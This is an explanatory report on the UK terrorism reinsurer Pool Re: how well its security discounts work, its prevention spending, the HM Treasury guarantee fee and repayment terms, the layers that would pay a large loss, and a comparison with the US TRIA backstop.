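A discount of this size will probably have little effect. The Leeds owner saves £600 a year, so if a vehicle barrier cost £50,000 (an invented figure), the discount would take more than 80 years to pay for it. Raising the discount would not help much, because even free terrorism cover would save the owner only £6,000 a year. Large landlords have a stronger incentive. One with £5 billion of property would pay about £600,000 at the same average rate and save £60,000, which could pay for some extra security work.

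Pool Re does not cover injuries or deaths, so the premium also leaves out the harm that many security measures are mainly meant to prevent. Gray has noted that terrorism is moving from large bombs towards attacks on people. Training staff to lock the doors during a knife attack could save lives without preventing much damage to the building, so an insurer that covers only property would have little financial reason to reward it.

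Some measures would also protect neighbours. If a barrier keeps a truck bomb away from the Leeds block and four similar blocks around it, the owner pays the whole cost but receives about a fifth of the protection. The owner would reasonably reject a barrier that cost more than its own share of the benefit, even if the street as a whole would gain.

Terrorists can also respond to security by choosing an easier target. If a barrier in one street sends an attacker to the next, the protected building is safer but the total damage may be just as great. Pool Re then saves nothing if it reinsures the buildings in both streets. If it reinsures only the protected building, it avoids a claim, but an uninsured business bears the loss. This could happen often, because most eligible businesses have no terrorism cover.

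The treaty weakens the incentive further unless insurers pass on the value of good security. The Leeds block might be one of 10,000 that its insurer covers, so making it safer would hardly change the price of reinsuring the whole portfolio. The insurer's retention gives it some reason to reward good security, but it would have to inspect buildings and adjust thousands of small premiums to do so.

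Not every insured risk has all of these problems. An insurer that wanted to make AI developers more careful, for instance, could have far fewer customers and charge each of them far more. The main lesson from Pool Re is that a discount doesn't necessarily work just because businesses claim it.

### Spending on prevention

Pool Re also pays for security directly. After the 2022 review, the Treasury allowed it to invest up to 1 per cent of its fund each year, or £74 million at the fund's current size, in making the country safer from terrorism. By comparison, a 10 per cent discount for every policyholder would cost about £27 million a year. The £74 million is a maximum, though, and Pool Re has described its early commitments only as multi-million-pound investments.

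The money goes through the Counter Terrorism Alliance, which Pool Re formed in 2023–24 with counter-terrorism police and the Home Office's Homeland Security Group. One of its first projects paid for trials of defences against drones, so that the government could update its guidance for police and businesses. Another paid for faster improvements to biometric checks at the border. Pool Re agreed to fund two more projects in 2024–25 and four in 2025–26.

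Spending of this kind avoids some of the weaknesses of discounts. No single owner would pay for better border checks, because almost all of the benefit would go to others. Pool Re reinsures property across the country, so it gains from preventing an attack anywhere its members insure property. Stopping attackers at the border also avoids diverting them to a less protected street. Businesses without terrorism cover benefit without paying, which is a reason for the government to contribute alongside Pool Re.

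It is hard to know what the money achieves, because nobody can easily count the attacks that a border check prevented. The government might also have paid for some of these projects itself, in which case Pool Re's money relieved the Home Office budget without making anyone safer. Clementi wrote that the work would not have been possible without Pool Re's support, but Pool Re has an interest in that conclusion. Some of the money also goes to helping people after an attack rather than preventing one, since one of the four latest projects is a support hub for victims of terrorism.

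Pool Re has separately committed about £128 million, or 1.7 per cent of its fund, to venture capital funds that invest in security technology. It chooses from managers approved under the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, a government programme run by the British Business Bank. Pool Re provides the money when a manager asks for it, and expects to earn a return. The technologies serve national security in general, and those that do reduce terrorism may take years to affect Pool Re's claims.

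## What the Treasury charges for its guarantee

Pool Re's largest yearly cost is the fee it pays the Treasury for an unlimited guarantee. The fee for 2025–26 was £233.1 million, or 87p for every £1 of premium revenue.

### The formula

Schedule 2 of the 2025 Retrocession Agreement entitles HM Treasury to 50 per cent of the premium Pool Re receives from its members, plus 25 per cent of Pool Re's annual profit. The first part is a share of gross premium, so Pool Re cannot subtract claims, staff costs or what it pays private reinsurers before calculating it.

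The Treasury receives its 25 per cent share of annual profit only for years in which Pool Re pays its members a dividend. The dividend is also 25 per cent of annual profit, so half the profit stays in the fund. Annual profit is, broadly, the increase in Pool Re's retained earnings over the year, after tax, or the reserves it can lawfully distribute if those are smaller. Pool Re and the Treasury can change any of these percentages by written agreement.

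The figures that Pool Re reported for the last two years work out as follows.

| £ million | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of premium | 129.0 | 131.9 |
| Quarter of annual profit | 86.4 | 101.2 |
| Treasury fee | 215.4 | 233.1 |

The £131.9 million is slightly less than half of the year's premium revenue of £266.7 million because Pool Re applies the 50 per cent to premium on contracts that began during the year, rather than to revenue.

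Almost all of the profit comes from investments. If a quarter of the profit for 2024–25 was £86.4 million, the whole was about £346 million. Adding back tax of £92.4 million gives a profit before tax of £438.0 million, and Pool Re's investments made £438.1 million that year. The half of the premium left after the Treasury took its share therefore just about covered private retrocession and Pool Re's other costs. In 2025–26 investments supplied about 98 per cent of profit before tax.

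This probably explains why HM Treasury's 2022 review described the second part of the fee as about a quarter of investment returns. The review also put the members' dividend at half of investment income, but this doesn't match the contract, which is consistent with the £86.4 million that members received for 2024–25.

If Pool Re skipped a dividend of £101.2 million, it would keep about £202 million, because the Treasury's profit share is linked to the dividend and would not be paid either.

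### Why the Treasury must wait for a Surplus

The Treasury can demand payment only when Pool Re has a Surplus, and can collect at most the amount by which Pool Re's adjusted retained earnings exceed £1 billion.

Suppose several attacks have reduced Pool Re's adjusted retained earnings to £1.05 billion, and it owes the Treasury £130 million (the figures are invented). The Treasury can collect £50 million and must wait for the other £80 million, which accrues interest at two percentage points above SONIA, an average of the rates at which banks borrow sterling overnight. If SONIA were 4 per cent, the £80 million would grow by about £5 million in a year.

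The contract gives no reason for the rule, but the rule stops the Treasury from depleting the pool's reserve when it is lowest. If the Treasury took its fee from a nearly empty reserve, it might have to lend the same money back after the next attack.

The Treasury's claim to the fee for 2025–26 would lapse if a lack of Surplus still prevented payment on 31 December 2028. But the Treasury may lose little more than the interest, because the calculation for each later year starts with half of all the premium since April 2025 and subtracts what the Treasury has already received. The calculation can include premium from years whose fees have lapsed, so if a Surplus returned in 2031, the Treasury could apparently still collect half of the premium from 2025–26.

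The dividend also stops if Pool Re has no Surplus when it files its annual accounts, and the Treasury's share of profit stops with it. If the Surplus returns, neither restarts until Pool Re and the Treasury agree in writing.

The rule has no practical effect now, because Pool Re would probably have to lose several billion pounds before its Surplus disappeared. The £1 billion threshold is now less than a seventh of the fund and about 0.04 per cent of the value Pool Re reinsures. After a catastrophe, the Treasury could start collecting its fee again while the fund was still small compared with the losses it might have to pay.

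### How the terms changed between 1993 and 2025

Pool Re signed its first agreement with the government in July 1993, but says it first paid the Treasury in 2001. The most likely reason for the delay is that the 1993 agreement also made the Treasury wait until Pool Re had built up a reserve. That would have taken time because Pool Re started without capital and its two costliest bombings came in its first few years. For fees still owing from 2012 to 2014, the successor agreement preserved the 1993 "limitations" on when the Treasury could claim payment. It did not restate them, however, so the original threshold may not have been £1 billion.

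That successor, HM Treasury's *Retrocession Agreement* (2015), took effect on 1 January 2015 and already contained the whole current formula: half of premium, a quarter of profit, a dividend of a quarter of profit and a threshold of £1 billion.

The fee appears to have been much lower before then. In the 2022 review, HM Treasury put the payment for 2019 at £270 million and the total to date at £1 billion "net", a word it did not define. If the total includes 2019, Pool Re paid about £730 million between 2001 and 2018, or roughly £41 million a year. The 2015 formula applied to the last four of those years, so the payments before 2015 were probably even smaller.

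By March 2026 Pool Re had paid the Treasury a total of £2.37 billion, well over half of it since the Treasury put the total at £1 billion. Pool Re took about 25 years to pay this much, but at the current rate it would pay the same amount again in about ten.

The reasons for the 2015 increase are unclear. In the contract, the parties stated only that they wished "to set out new terms", and neither gave the old rate nor justified the new one. Plausibly, the fee rose because the costliest bombings were nearly twenty years earlier and Pool Re could afford to pay more. But a long run of years without a very large claim could equally have supported a lower fee, since each year of saving made Pool Re less likely to call on the guarantee.

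The parties signed another agreement on 12 February 2019, around the time that Pool Re began to cover firms that lose trade without suffering damage. The percentages were the same in 2015 and 2022, so the 2019 agreement probably did not change them. The main change to the fee in HM Treasury's *Retrocession Agreement* (2022) was a technical one, replacing LIBOR, an older benchmark for lending between banks, with SONIA in the calculation of interest.

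The 2025 agreement switched the yearly calculation from calendar years to years starting in April, to match the new treaty, but kept both percentages and the £1 billion threshold. The formula has stayed the same since 2015, although Pool Re's cover, its pricing and its members' retentions have all changed.

### Whether the fee follows the risk

HM Treasury has called its relationship with Pool Re commercial. A commercial reinsurer setting a price would estimate its average yearly loss, then add its expenses and a return on the capital it must hold in case of a bad year. The Treasury instead takes a share of Pool Re's income, under a formula that includes none of these amounts.

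Half of the fee's formula partly reflects risk. Pool Re now prices its cover with a model of terrorist attacks, so if the modelled risk rises, members should pay Pool Re more and Pool Re should pay the Treasury more. But Pool Re charges premiums for all losses above its members' retentions, and its own fund could pay for most plausible bombings. The Treasury pays only for losses that exhaust Pool Re's resources. If medium-sized bombings became more common but chemical attacks did not, premiums and the fee would rise even though the Treasury's risk had hardly changed.

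The Treasury's share of Pool Re's profit can move in the opposite direction to its risk. One extra percentage point of return on a £7.4 billion fund is £74 million. Before tax, a quarter of that is £18.5 million, which would raise the current fee by about 8 per cent. But a larger fund can pay for a larger attack, so the Treasury's risk has fallen. A bad year in the markets shrinks the fund, makes a call on the guarantee more likely and reduces what the Treasury earns for providing it.

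This happened on a small scale in 2025–26. The fee rose by £17.7 million, and £14.8 million of that came from profit. Pool Re's fund grew over the year. The official terrorism threat level also rose around the end of the year, so the overall risk may have gone up, but that was not why the fee rose.

After a very large attack, claims would wipe out the pool's profit for the year and deplete its fund, so the Treasury would earn least when it was most exposed to a second attack. A private reinsurer would normally raise its price after such a loss. There is a good argument for the Treasury to lower its price instead, since the pool would need money to recover and its members could not easily buy cover elsewhere. But a fee set this way would ease a crisis rather than reflect the risk the Treasury bears.

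Another problem with higher retentions is that they can cut the Treasury's fee while barely reducing its exposure to the largest attacks. In the earlier example of an insurer with five buildings on one street, raising the retention from £20 million to £40 million cut Pool Re's average cost from £80,000 a year to £60,000. If the premium fell by the same amount, the Treasury's half would drop from £40,000 to £30,000. But an attack that devastated a whole city would cost Pool Re only £20 million less on this portfolio, out of a total loss of tens of billions of pounds.

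In its 2022 review, HM Treasury wrote that higher retentions for conventional attacks would "rapidly reduce" its remuneration while having little impact on the most extreme risks to taxpayers. It added that the existing split of premium and investment income had not been designed for a scheme that was handing risk back to private insurers. The Treasury said it would approve the change only if any fall in its income reflected a proportionate fall in risk.

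The 2025 agreement nevertheless kept the same formula. So far this has not cost the Treasury anything, because Pool Re's premium revenue rose slightly in the first year of the treaty. But that year is a weak test, because Pool Re was still keeping premiums close to the old tariff. The accounts for 2026–27, the first year in which premiums are not linked to that tariff, should provide better evidence.

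Price cuts also reduce the fee without reducing the risk. In the 2022 review, the Treasury supported a 20 per cent cut in Pool Re's prices to make terrorism cover more affordable, and Pool Re later cut them by 14 per cent on average. The Treasury gave up 50p for every £1 this took off premiums. The discount for insurers that include terrorism cover in small businesses' policies could have a similar effect, because it lowers the price of each member's reinsurance while extending the Treasury's guarantee to thousands more businesses.

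The formula is partly right in that the fee falls when Pool Re buys more private retrocession, which reduces the Treasury's risk. The fee falls because the purchase lowers Pool Re's profit, of which the Treasury takes a share. An extra £10 million spent on private cover would reduce the fee by up to £2.5 million, but this reduction matches the reduction in the Treasury's risk only by accident.

### How the fee compares with private prices

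Pool Re spent £52.2 million on £2.75 billion of private retrocession in 2025–26, or about 1.9p for each £1 of cover. It paid the Treasury a fee of £233.1 million, about four and a half times what it spent on retrocession. At the private price, that fee would have bought roughly £12.3 billion of cover.

The comparison is imperfect, because the Treasury is selling something different. Three of the differences suggest that its cover should cost less per pound:

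- The private reinsurers pay first, so an attack is much more likely to reach them than the Treasury.
- The Treasury lends money and expects Pool Re to repay it, whereas a private reinsurer does not get its money back.
- Pool Re's past fees count towards what the Treasury would pay after a large loss.

Other differences make the Treasury's guarantee more valuable. It has no upper limit, and no private reinsurer sells unlimited cover, so there is no market price to compare it with. The private cover also has tighter terms, such as a £25 million limit on what it pays for businesses that lose trade without suffering damage. Private reinsurers can raise their prices or leave after an attack, as they did in 1992. The Treasury can also end its agreement, but until then its percentages stay the same.

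The price of private cover responds to the market. When Pool Re renewed its private cover in March 2026, it paid 14 per cent less after allowing for changes in risk, while the Treasury's percentages did not change. Cheaper private cover would slightly raise the Treasury fee, because it would increase Pool Re's profit.

The fee can also be judged by how often the Treasury could pay out without losing money. Suppose it had to lend £20 billion (an invented figure) and never recovered any of it. Ignoring interest, a fee of £233.1 million a year would cover the average cost if this happened once every 86 years. If Pool Re eventually repaid half, the fee would be enough even if it happened once every 43 years. Attacks on that scale are probably much rarer, which would make the fee more than enough. But there is no record of chemical or nuclear attacks on British cities to estimate the odds from,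 and the guarantee would also cover losses far above £20 billion.

The guarantee also saves Pool Re money in years without an attack. Solvency II rules normally require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a very bad year, but Pool Re is exempt because of the guarantee. Using the standard method of calculation, the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated for the 2022 review that Pool Re would otherwise need £12.5 billion for conventional attacks alone. Pool Re's fund was then about £6.9 billion, leaving a gap of £5.6 billion. If investors wanted a return of 8 per cent a year (an invented rate), filling the gap would cost about £450 million a year, nearly twice the current fee.

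The £12.5 billion estimate is also rough. HM Treasury noted that an insurer using its own model could need much less capital than the standard method requires. But the estimate left out chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks, for which Pool Re would need more capital. Although the fee looks expensive compared with private retrocession, it looks cheap compared with the capital the guarantee replaces.

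The Treasury's review set out to test whether the guarantee was good value for taxpayers, with help from the Government Actuary's Department. It did not publish an estimate of the Treasury's average loss or conclude that the fee was too high or too low. It considered capping the guarantee at £30 billion or £100 billion, but did not discuss how much less Pool Re should pay for a capped guarantee. Under the present formula, Pool Re would pay the same fee under either cap unless its premiums or profit changed.

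The review treated the fee as a reason to keep covering nuclear attacks. If the scheme excluded them, the Treasury would have a smaller contractual liability, but businesses would have almost nowhere else to buy cover. After a nuclear attack, any government would face great pressure to help uninsured businesses, so the Treasury might pay for much of the damage without having collected a fee for the risk.

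The fee makes most sense as a share of the pool's income, and it resembles what an investor would take for backing the company. It is more practical than a price based on risk in some ways, because anyone with Pool Re's accounts can check it, and Pool Re and the Treasury don't have to agree every year on the probability of a catastrophe. However, Pool Re and the public can learn very little from a change in the fee about whether the guarantee has become more or less risky for taxpayers.

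### Where the money goes

Pool Re writes that its past payments to the Treasury "are held to the credit of Pool Re" in case of a claim. Readers could take this to mean that the Treasury keeps £2.37 billion in an account for terrorism losses. The Treasury used similar language in 2022, but said it held only "a portion" of the money this way.

Under the 1993 Act, however, the fee goes into the Consolidated Fund, the government's general account. The Retrocession Agreement does not require the Treasury to put the fee in a separate fund, invest it or save it for claims. Under the agreement, past fees affect how much each side owes after a large loss. The Treasury most likely keeps a record of what Pool Re has paid and uses the money like any other government income.

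Pool Re counts the £2.37 billion in fees as part of £13.1 billion of capital available for claims, and Clementi wrote that close to £13 billion "now sits between the UK taxpayer and a terrorism event". If the Treasury has not set the fees aside, it would have to raise that £2.37 billion through taxes or borrowing when Pool Re needed it. The protection outside the government's general account is closer to £10.7 billion.

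The fees have still benefited taxpayers. If the government used them to borrow less, it now has less debt and can more easily borrow to help Pool Re after an attack, much as if it had saved the money. If it used them for extra spending on other public services, taxpayers benefited from those services but still face the future cost of the guarantee. The fees go into the Consolidated Fund with tax revenue, so there is no practical way to tell which happened.

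## How a large loss would be paid and the Treasury repaid

After a certified attack, Pool Re's members, its fund, private investors and reinsurers would all pay before the Treasury lent anything. Pool Re's latest annual report shows the order as layers, each of which starts to pay when the one before it runs out. On 31 March 2026 the layers were as follows.

| Layer | Size (£ billion) | Running total (£ billion) |
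|---|---|---|
| Members' retentions | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| First slice of the fund | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Catastrophe bond | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Private retrocession | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| Rest of the fund | 6.99 | 10.74 |
| Past Treasury fees | 2.37 | 13.11 |
| Treasury loan | No limit | No limit |

### The layers before the Treasury

Members bear the first losses through their retentions, and Pool Re pays the next £0.45 billion from its fund. It could buy private cover for this slice too, but cover that starts at a lower loss is more likely to pay out and so costs more.

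The next £0.10 billion comes from a catastrophe bond. Investors buy the bond from Baltic PCC, a British company that exists only to issue these bonds, and receive interest. If terrorism losses reach the bond's layer, Pool Re takes some or all of the investors' money. Otherwise they get it back at the end of the term, three years for the current bonds. Because investors pay at the start, Pool Re doesn't depend on their being able to pay after an attack. Pool Re first issued such a bond in 2019, and its first three issues raised £275 million in total, according to Artemis' *Pool Re completes renewal of £2.75bn retrocession placement*.

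Private reinsurers then provide £2.75 billion. This is aggregate cover, which adds together the losses from separate attacks. When it raised the total from £2.4 billion, Pool Re (2025) said the cover included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and, to a limited extent, cyber-attacks. The rest of the fund pays only after this cover is used up, so most of the fund is protected from all but the largest attacks.

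Pool Re has never had a claim anywhere near the top of this stack. If one attack now led to £634 million of claims on Pool Re, the total it has paid since 1993, they would use up the first slice of the fund and all of the bond. Private reinsurers would pay the last £84 million, and the remaining £6.99 billion of the fund would be untouched.

Members' retentions rose in April 2026, and Pool Re issued a second £100 million bond alongside the existing one. Together, these changes added about £0.18 billion to the private money that would be used before the Treasury pays.

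### A loss of £20 billion

Suppose terrorists contaminate a large part of central London with radioactive material, and the insured loss is £20 billion (an invented figure). On the March 2026 figures, members pay £0.45 billion and Pool Re pays £0.45 billion from the first slice of its fund. The bond provides £0.10 billion and private reinsurers £2.75 billion. Pool Re then spends the remaining £6.99 billion of its fund, which brings the total to £10.74 billion. Past fees paid to the Treasury count for another £2.37 billion, and the loan covers the last £6.89 billion. With the extra private money added in April 2026, the loan would be about £6.71 billion.

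This calculation assumes that every layer pays in full. Some layers could pay less, and the Treasury would then have to pay more.

The £0.45 billion of retentions is the most that all members together could have to pay in a year. A member that insures no property in London would pay nothing after an attack there. If the affected members held only two-thirds of the retentions, they would pay £0.30 billion, and the loan would be £0.15 billion larger.

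If the only losses from an attack were to businesses that suffered no damage, private cover would pay at most £25 million, leaving more than £2.7 billion of that layer unused.

The fund could also shrink when Pool Re needed it. About three-quarters of it is in government and corporate bonds, and about a tenth is in shares. If the attack frightened investors and the fund lost 10 per cent of its value before Pool Re could sell its investments, the Treasury would have to provide another £0.74 billion. Pool Re's list of emerging risks includes a financial crisis that coincides with a large claim.

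A second attack in the same year would be much worse for the Treasury, which would have to pay almost all of the second loss. Members that had already reached their annual limits would pay nothing more. The fund would be empty, and the private layers would be used up unless Pool Re had managed to replace them.

### When the Treasury would pay

Under Article 2 of the Retrocession Agreement, published by HM Treasury, the Treasury pays the amount by which Pool Re's net claims exceed its own retention. Net claims are what Pool Re has paid to members, less what it can recover from private reinsurers and the bond. Once Pool Re has settled the claims, its retention is roughly what its accumulated earnings would have been if it had paid no claims since April 2025. The agreement does not name a sum at which the guarantee starts to pay.

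In the example, members pass £19.55 billion of claims to Pool Re. Private cover pays £2.85 billion of this, leaving £16.70 billion. Pool Re pays its own retention of £7.44 billion, which is about the size of the fund. The Treasury pays the remaining £9.26 billion, not £6.89 billion.

The difference is the £2.37 billion of past fees. They appear as a layer in Pool Re's stack, but Pool Re no longer has the money, and under the contract they do not count towards Pool Re's retention. The Treasury would have to pay for that layer in cash as well. The fees affect only the later calculation of how much of the £9.26 billion Pool Re must repay.

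Pool Re reports its claims and finances to the Treasury within 60 days of the end of each quarter. Normally it must pay a claim before it can recover the money, but this would not work if it had run out. Article 7 therefore allows the Treasury to pay in advance when two conditions hold:

- Pool Re's claims, reserves and expenses for the year exceed 120 per cent of that year's premium, or about £320 million at the current level.
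- Pool Re's cash and investments will not cover the claims due in the next quarter.

The Treasury must agree that the first condition holds, but it cannot unreasonably refuse or delay. A catastrophe would easily meet this condition, so the timing of an advance would depend on when Pool Re ran out of money. Large claims take time to settle. If Pool Re paid out £1 billion a quarter (an invented rate), it might not need an advance for more than two years.

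The advance covers the next quarter's liabilities above 120 per cent of the year's premium, less any earlier advances. If £2 billion were due, the first advance would be about £1.68 billion. Pool Re would have to find the other £320 million from premiums or elsewhere until the Treasury settled up with it. It can ask the Treasury to guarantee a bank loan, but the Treasury may refuse. Pool Re must return any excess it receives in advances.

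The Treasury also covers the missing money if a private reinsurer fails to pay, and it keeps anything Pool Re later recovers from that reinsurer. If Pool Re is more than 60 days late in paying a member, the Treasury can pay the member directly.

Nobody has used these clauses, and some of them may not work as written. Read literally, the contract counts the private cover twice, because it subtracts private recoveries from Pool Re's claims and also adds them to Pool Re's own retention. In the example, the Treasury would then pay only £6.41 billion, leaving Pool Re £2.85 billion short. The parties almost certainly did not intend this, and Pool Re's published layers count the private cover once. If they disagreed after an attack, they would have to go to arbitration.

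### What Pool Re would owe back

Pool Re calls the guarantee a loan facility, but the contract uses the usual insurance term, "indemnify", for the Treasury's payments and requires Pool Re to repay them through an extra premium.

Schedule 2 sets the amount. For any year, the Treasury can claim whichever is larger:

- the ordinary fees it has not yet received
- everything it has paid out under the guarantee, less all the fees it has received since 1993.

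After the £20 billion attack, the second amount is £9.26 billion minus £2.37 billion, or £6.89 billion. The Treasury cannot add the ordinary fee on top. If Pool Re then paid the Treasury £100 million, the debt would fall by that amount, minus any interest included in the payment. While the debt lasted, the Treasury would in effect be guaranteeing Pool Re against the next attack for no fee beyond the interest on the old debt.

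The rule also means that Pool Re does not have to repay the first £2.37 billion the Treasury pays. If the loss were £12 billion, the Treasury would pay £1.26 billion and Pool Re would owe none of it back. The Treasury would still have received more in fees since 1993 than it had paid out. Up to the £2.37 billion limit, it acts like an ordinary insurer, which keeps the premiums and pays the claim. Pool Re can use this credit only once, because the calculation adds up all the Treasury's payments under the 2022 and 2025 agreements.

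Interest on the debt is two percentage points above SONIA, as for an unpaid fee, and compounds every quarter. It runs from the day the Treasury pays or the start of the year covered by the calculation, whichever is later. The Treasury can collect the debt, like the fee, only out of a Surplus.

### What happens if there is no Surplus

The claim for each year lapses on the same timetable as an unpaid fee, and the debt comes back in the next year's calculation.

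Suppose the Treasury pays the whole £9.26 billion on 1 October 2026 and SONIA stays at 4 per cent, so Pool Re owes interest at 6 per cent (the date and the rate are invented).

The claim for 2026–27 is £6.89 billion plus interest from October 2026. If Pool Re still has no Surplus on 31 December 2029, that claim lapses. But the calculation for 2027–28 also includes everything the Treasury has paid, so it gives a claim for the same £6.89 billion, with interest from 1 April 2027. The Treasury permanently loses only the first six months of interest, which has compounded to about £245 million.

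If there is still no Surplus on 31 December 2030, the claim for 2027–28 lapses too. The claim for 2028–29 replaces it, with interest from 1 April 2028, and the Treasury loses another year's interest, worth about £500 million. This can continue for as long as Pool Re has no Surplus. Each new claim includes the original £6.89 billion and the more recent interest, so the Treasury loses only the oldest interest.

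Lapsing therefore limits how much interest can build up. In this example, the debt stays between about £8.1 billion and £8.6 billion. If Pool Re had borrowed the same amount from a bank at 6 per cent and paid nothing for 20 years, it would owe nearly £23 billion.

The Treasury can claim the £6.89 billion again only if there is a calculation for a later year. If either side ended the agreement by ordinary notice and Pool Re had no Surplus by the deadline, the claim for the final year would apparently lapse permanently. A new agreement could prevent this by including payments made under the old one, as the 2025 agreement does for any payments under the 2022 agreement.

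### Whether Pool Re could repay

At 6 per cent, a year's interest on £6.89 billion is about £413 million, about one and a half times Pool Re's annual premium of £267 million. The interest would exceed the premium whenever SONIA was above about 1.9 per cent.

Pool Re also could not spend all of its premium on repayment. In 2025–26 it had roughly £150 million of premium left after paying for private retrocession and its other costs, but before paying the Treasury fee. The attack would also have used up the investments that now supply almost all of its profit.

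Pool Re would also have to rebuild its earnings to £1 billion before it paid the Treasury anything. If it saved £150 million a year and earned 4 per cent on the money (an invented return), this would take about six years. It could then pay the Treasury about £190 million a year, including the return on the £1 billion it kept. If the Treasury charged no interest, repaying the £6.89 billion would take another 36 years.

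Even this may be optimistic, because the Surplus test is unclear. To work out whether it has a Surplus, Pool Re must ignore any amount it "is entitled to receive" from the Treasury. The phrase probably refers only to money still due, in which case Pool Re would start from about zero once the Treasury had paid. But if the phrase also covers money the Treasury has already paid, Pool Re would start at minus £9.26 billion. It would then have to earn more than £10 billion before the Treasury could collect anything, by which time it would hold more than enough to repay the whole debt.

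If the more favourable reading is right, Pool Re would pay £190 million a year forever, starting in the seventh year. At a government borrowing rate of 4 per cent (also invented), those payments would be worth about £3.8 billion at the time of the attack. The Treasury would have paid out £9.26 billion, so at current premiums taxpayers would bear more than half of that.

If Pool Re instead raised its prices enough to triple its premium income to £800 million, and its costs stayed the same, it would have about £680 million a year left. It could rebuild the £1 billion in about 18 months, then repay the £6.89 billion, without interest, in about ten more years. At the average rate, cover for the £50 million Leeds office block would rise from about £6,000 a year to £18,000.

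It is hard to know whether Pool Re could charge this much. More owners would probably want terrorism cover after such an attack, and some lenders might insist on it. But any owner could avoid helping to repay the Treasury by going without cover, and owners in towns at low risk of attack would have the most reason to do so. Pool Re's costs might also rise, since private reinsurers would probably charge more or withdraw.

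Members would have little reason to support a large increase in premiums. Their dividend would have stopped, and the Treasury could take everything above £1 billion until Pool Re had cleared the debt, so members would be collecting higher premiums from customers mainly to pay the government.

The contract gives the Treasury no easy way to insist on repayment. Pool Re's board sets premiums, and the contract sets no timetable. Article 8 requires only that the two sides "discuss the details" of repayment once the Treasury looks likely to have to pay. The Treasury could threaten to withdraw the guarantee, which Pool Re would need more than ever. But if it ended the agreement by ordinary notice, Pool Re would lose most of its future premiums and the Treasury would probably lose its claim. Both sides would therefore have good reason to negotiate new terms, which would probably matter more than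 the interest rate in the current contract.

### How far it is a loan

The guarantee is more like an English student loan, which graduates repay only when they earn above a threshold, than a bank loan. Pool Re owes interest, and the debt survives while the agreement continues, but a bank would not normally agree to wait indefinitely for a borrower to become profitable, or to give up its oldest interest each year. Student loans have fixed repayment rates, whereas Pool Re's repayments would depend on the premiums its board chose to charge.

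How much taxpayers would get back also depends on the size of the attack. In the example of a £12 billion loss, they would get back none of the £1.26 billion, although past fees would already have covered it. After a £20 billion loss, they could recover much of the £6.89 billion if businesses went on paying much higher premiums for more than a decade. After a £100 billion loss, Pool Re would owe nearly £87 billion. Interest at 6 per cent would be about £5.2 billion a year, almost 20 times its current premium. No plausible increase in premiums could repay that debt, so most of the money would in effect be a grant.

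Repaying the Treasury through higher premiums would also shift the cost of the attack to businesses that bought terrorism cover in later years, including some that had suffered no loss and some that did not exist when the attack happened.

### How the liability appears in official accounts

Pool Re's annual report, which the government presents to Parliament, says that the company would draw on public funds if claims exceeded its resources. The National Audit Office accepted that Pool Re could keep operating for at least another year, partly because of its fund and the Retrocession Agreement. The auditor did not treat claims as a significant risk to the accuracy of the accounts, since Pool Re had no material losses in that year or the year before. This is reasonable for auditing one year's figures, but it does not show what a catastrophe might cost taxpayers.

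The Office for National Statistics counts Pool Re as part of central government. In the national accounts, Pool Re's fund is therefore government money, and a Treasury loan to Pool Re would cancel out as a loan within government. The members, bond investors and private reinsurers, who are outside government, would pay £3.3 billion of the £20 billion loss. The other £16.7 billion would be a cost to the public sector.

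## How the free American backstop differs, and the case for charging before or after a loss

The United States also promises to pay for terrorism losses too large for private insurers, but it charges them nothing for the promise. If the federal government has to pay, it will recover money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies across the country. This makes the American scheme post-funded, whereas Pool Re is pre-funded because its members pay premiums before any loss occurs.

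Congress created the scheme in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), for much the same reason Britain created Pool Re. American insurers used to include terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused insured losses of about $59 billion in 2024 prices, and reinsurers bore about two-thirds of that, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism. Congress set TRIA to expire after three years, hoping that private insurers could cover the risk themselves by then, and has since extended it four times.

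The United States has no equivalent of Pool Re and no fund. Each insurer sets its own price for terrorism cover and keeps the premium. After an attack, it would claim directly from the US Treasury.

### TRIA's terms

Insurers that sell the types of commercial property and casualty insurance that TRIA lists must offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover, though they can choose the price and customers can decline. The backstop applies only to attacks that the Secretary of the Treasury certifies, and an attack must cause at least $5 million of losses to be certified. The government pays nothing unless certified attacks cause more than $200 million of insured losses in a calendar year. Each insurer first bears a deductible, the American term for a retention, equal to 20 per cent of the premium it earned on the listed types of insurance in the previous year. The government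 then pays 80 per cent of the insurer's losses above the deductible. Once the year's insured losses reach $100 billion, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible pays any more. Afterwards the US Treasury must recover some or all of its money, plus 40 per cent, through a surcharge on every policy of the listed types, whether or not the customer bought terrorism cover.

Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion in premiums last year and an attack costs it $500 million. The insurer pays the first $200 million. The government pays $240 million of the remaining $300 million, and the insurer pays the other $60 million.

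The American backstop bases an insurer's deductible on its total commercial premium, so two insurers with equal premiums have the same deductible even if one covers rural warehouses and the other covers skyscrapers. Pool Re instead bases each member's retention on the terrorism risk the member has taken on.

TRIA covers some losses that Pool Re does not, including injuries to employees. Its definition of terrorism is also broader in one respect, because an individual acting alone can commit a certified act. But American insurers can often exclude nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). When they do, the government has no insured loss to share.

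The US Treasury has never certified an attack under TRIA, so nobody has tested the payments or the surcharge.

### The renewal before Congress

TRIA expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 on 29 June 2026 to extend it to 2034 (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*, 2026). The Senate unanimously passed its own extension to 2034 on 28 September. The two bills differ, so the chambers still had to agree on one text (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026).

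The House bill would raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million starting in 2029 and require the US Treasury to announce when it starts considering whether to certify an attack. The US Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in April, would change only the expiry date and the deadlines for collecting surcharges. Neither bill would make insurers pay for the federal cover in advance.

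Congress missed the deadline to renew TRIA at the end of 2014, and the scheme lapsed for 12 days. A coalition of policyholders told the US Treasury that, when a renewal ran late, insurers had issued policies whose terrorism cover would end if TRIA expired. Pool Re's guarantee has no fixed expiry date, although HM Treasury can end it on 120 days' notice.

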